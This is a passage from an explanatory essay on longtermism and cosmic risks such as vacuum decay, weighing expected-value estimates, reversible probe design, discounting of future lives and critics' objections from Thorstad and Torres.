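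If Forethought is right, today's work could have a larger and more lasting effect than Thorstad and Tarsney suggest. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance of an early intelligence explosion, a 10% chance that people then lock in the rules for settlement, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that work done now adds an effective safeguard. Multiplying these gives a c of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, close to the level at which work on vacuum decay matched work on pandemics. Only the one-in-three figure comes from Forethought, but the example shows that the effect of today's work depends heavily on whether such rules are coming soon.

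The future may be less fixed than this suggests. A reader of Forethought's summary asked what would happen if several lasting institutions with different values came into conflict. Competition between them might keep changing the outcome, much as natural selection does. Forethought's author isn't confident that the future will become fixed either, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The most useful preparation may be to keep early decisions reversible. Launching probes is hard to reverse, but their designers could make them follow later instructions. If a probe left at 99% of the speed of light, a correction sent ten years later would reach it about a thousand years after launch, long before it got to even the Andromeda galaxy. Someone might misuse this channel, so the designers would have to decide whose messages the probe should accept. Still, it would let settlers leave before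 anyone knew whether vacuum decay is possible.

### Rejecting longtermism

Some critics reject the whole approach on the grounds that benefits matter less the later they come. At a discount of 1% per year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and vacuum decay in a million years counts for practically nothing. Many philosophers find this hard to accept because they can't see why a date alone should make suffering or happiness matter less.

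A better objection is that we may not know whether our efforts help. If researchers identified the machines able to trigger vacuum decay, they could warn governments, but they could also show a blackmailer what to build. The factor c might then be negative, and we could not learn its sign by estimating the number of future lives more precisely. This worry is especially serious for cosmic hazards, since nobody will see the results of today's work for centuries, if ever.

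Other critics object to what longtermism might lead people to neglect or excuse. Thorstad notes that some people would find it wrong, rather than admirable, to divert resources from fighting poverty or racial injustice for the sake of the distant future. Torres, who warned about war between space colonies, now considers longtermism dangerous because people who believe vast numbers of future lives are at stake could excuse terrible harm to those alive today.

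Critics who care only about the present would still have reason to worry about an experiment that might trigger vacuum decay in their lifetimes, since the decay would kill everyone they care about. They can support strict safety reviews for new machines without accepting the calculations about future galaxies. But they would see little reason to spend money now on preventing what settlers might do in a million years.
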